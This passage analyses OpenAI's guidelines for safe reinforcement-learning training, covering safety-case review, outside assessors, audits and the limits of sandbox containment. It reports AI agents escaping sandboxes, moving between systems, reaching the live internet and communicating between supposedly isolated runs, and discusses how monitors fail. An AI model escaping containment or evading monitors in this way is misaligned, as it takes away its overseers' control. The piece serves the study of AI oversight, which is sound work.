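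OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. To test containment, OpenAI wants to attack the sandbox with checkpoints, saved versions of the model from the training run. This is sensible because training changes the demands on the sandbox during the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the attacks should also cover every service the model could touch, including the internet cache. Under the guidelines, agent transcripts go into storage that nobody can overwrite.

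*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes how the approval process should work. After the training team writes its case, another member of the team writes a dissent report, looking for gaps in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal overseers can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a newly found vulnerability, could invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

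The dissent report is probably the best protection against paper safety, provided that its author doesn't suffer for writing a harsh one. The vetoes are worth having too, but they share a common cause of failure, because everyone who holds one works for the same company and is under the same pressure to train the next model.

In the British nuclear industry, the company that runs a site writes the safety case, and a separate body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, assesses it and can withhold permission. OpenAI's guidelines give no outside body that power.

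Aviation regulators also set a numerical target: a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so manufacturers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and evidence that the parts fail independently. Sandbox developers lack both kinds of data, which seems at least as serious an obstacle as the one OpenAI names, the "emergent complexity" of each new level of AI capability.

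Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that, under international aviation rules, an investigation is meant to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. OpenAI also promises to look for root causes, publish its findings and notify affected outsiders quickly, but it would investigate itself. Its guidelines hold senior leaders accountable for incidents in their performance reviews. This may make the leaders more careful, but it could also make their staff slower to report near misses.

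David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports before he left, thinks the company falls well short of nuclear safety standards. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that AI companies lack the layers of redundancy and the slow, careful planning that keep one human error from causing a disaster. He is criticizing how the company works between launches, which a better safety report would not necessarily change.

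thezvi thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of where it is now, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count it as an incident whenever a model tries to misbehave, even if a barrier stops it. For a sandbox this would be a clear improvement, because blocked attempts show how much load the barriers are under. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside and outside the company, which is the kind of division Feakins and colleagues warn about.

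### The restart on 1 October

OpenAI restarted its frontier training three days after publishing the guidelines, and announced the restart on 23 October. Readers can compare this decision with the four subclaims in the example.

The evidence is strongest on internet connections, because OpenAI had barred live internet access from frontier training, which removes that route instead of guarding it. OpenAI also had red-teaming results on whether a model could break out. In the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used.

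A test like this shows that certain holes existed. To show that few remain, OpenAI would have to repeat the attack on the repaired environment and report how far the agents got, but the statement contains no such result. The agents had also found ways to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated, and it is unclear how many of these OpenAI closed and how many it only began to monitor. OpenAI reported better monitoring and shutdown systems for stopping a breach.

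Outsiders had verified very little of this. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. Their work ended about seven weeks before the restart, so it covered neither the September escape nor the rebuilt sandbox. By late October, they still had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI, and the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact.

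OpenAI made the decision itself, and The Tribune's account doesn't name anyone who approved it. Under the guidelines, any of the senior reviewers could have stopped the restart, but OpenAI was still putting them into practice. In November, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That statement doesn't establish whether either body considered this one.

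OpenAI also had a reason to hurry. It later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

The restart may well have been the right decision. The published evidence gives good reason to think the environment was safer on 1 October than on 20 September. But outsiders cannot judge from it whether the environment was safe enough, because OpenAI has not publicly stated what level of risk it accepted or what finding would have kept training paused.

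### Four outside assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
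| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope. No assessor on the list is assigned to test whether the sandbox itself can contain a model. In a containment case, these assessments would mainly help establish how often models try to escape and whether anyone would notice.

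Some of the publication terms are better than in the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce's terms are stricter, since it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

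Critics say these terms fall well short of the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and chooses which staff they can interview. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that assessors have no access to Slack, where much of a company's daily discussion takes place, and that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

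Some of the critics have interests of their own. The publisher of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, and the three researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. The terms still support the critics' main point, because an employee studying the same question could ask any colleague about it. OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. That worry is a stronger reason to control what assessors take away or publish than to control whom they talk to.

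thezvi still welcomes the assessments, since the partners are credible and the work is useful. For sandboxes, the most valuable addition would be cheap. If an assessor could pick a running workload without notice and try a few connections from inside it, nobody would have to rely on OpenAI's description of its network.

### Accords, audits and courts

OpenAI's contracts with assessors last for weeks or months, and the company can decline to renew them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessors' work as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and, according to NDTV Profit, legally unenforceable,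 although Trump called it "morally binding".

Illinois' SB 315 is legislation that addresses audits. What an audit can establish about a sandbox depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. An auditor who only reads documents can confirm that a company followed its own procedures. OpenAI might have passed such an audit in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. To judge whether the sandbox would hold, an auditor needs access to the live system and the skill to attack it. At AISI's estimated rate, hacking ability grows about sixfold in a year, so an annual audit would need expiry conditions like those described earlier.

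OpenAI has since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. Safeguards would then be reviewed as capabilities grow instead of on fixed dates. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the thresholds, but favours defining them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore be a poor guide to how much a model will test its sandbox's limits, since agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe theirs.

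Courts may also make such judgements. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general describes as 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, according to thezvi.

### Is containment undecidable?

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that containing a general superintelligence is impossible in principle, which would make a safety case pointless. The proof, based on the halting problem, treats containment as requiring a procedure that always determines in advance whether a program would harm people, and shows that no such procedure can exist. The result applies to a superintelligence because a superintelligence could run any program, on data as complicated as the world itself. By similar reasoning,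 no procedure can always determine whether a given program is superintelligent.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on the definition of containment, and a sandbox designer can reject that definition in several ways. One is to accept a checker that errs on the side of safety, approving a program only when it can prove the program harmless. The theorem allows such a checker, though it will refuse many harmless programs. A safety case requires even less than proof, since its claim is only that the risk is below a stated level.

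Another way is to restrict what can come out. Suppose a sandbox outputs only a pass or fail for each of ten tasks. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outputs, and staff can decide in advance what they would do with each. The limit doesn't depend on predicting what the program inside will do, so it holds for any program, however intelligent. But engineers have to establish that the actual machine has no other output channel.

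A designer can also use a monitor that watches the program as it runs and halts it if it is about to break a rule. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation happens at an identifiable step, such as "no connection goes to an unlisted address". It can't enforce "the agent never harms anyone", because the harm may come much later, from something that looked harmless when it left the sandbox.

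The reply is therefore strongest when the output is small and simple. An agent that returns a 10-kilobyte program has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, far too many to examine in advance. If staff then run that program on an ordinary computer, they again have to judge what an arbitrary program will do. They can try it in a second sandbox first, but if the program is meant to do real work, somebody must eventually decide whether to run it outside a sandbox.
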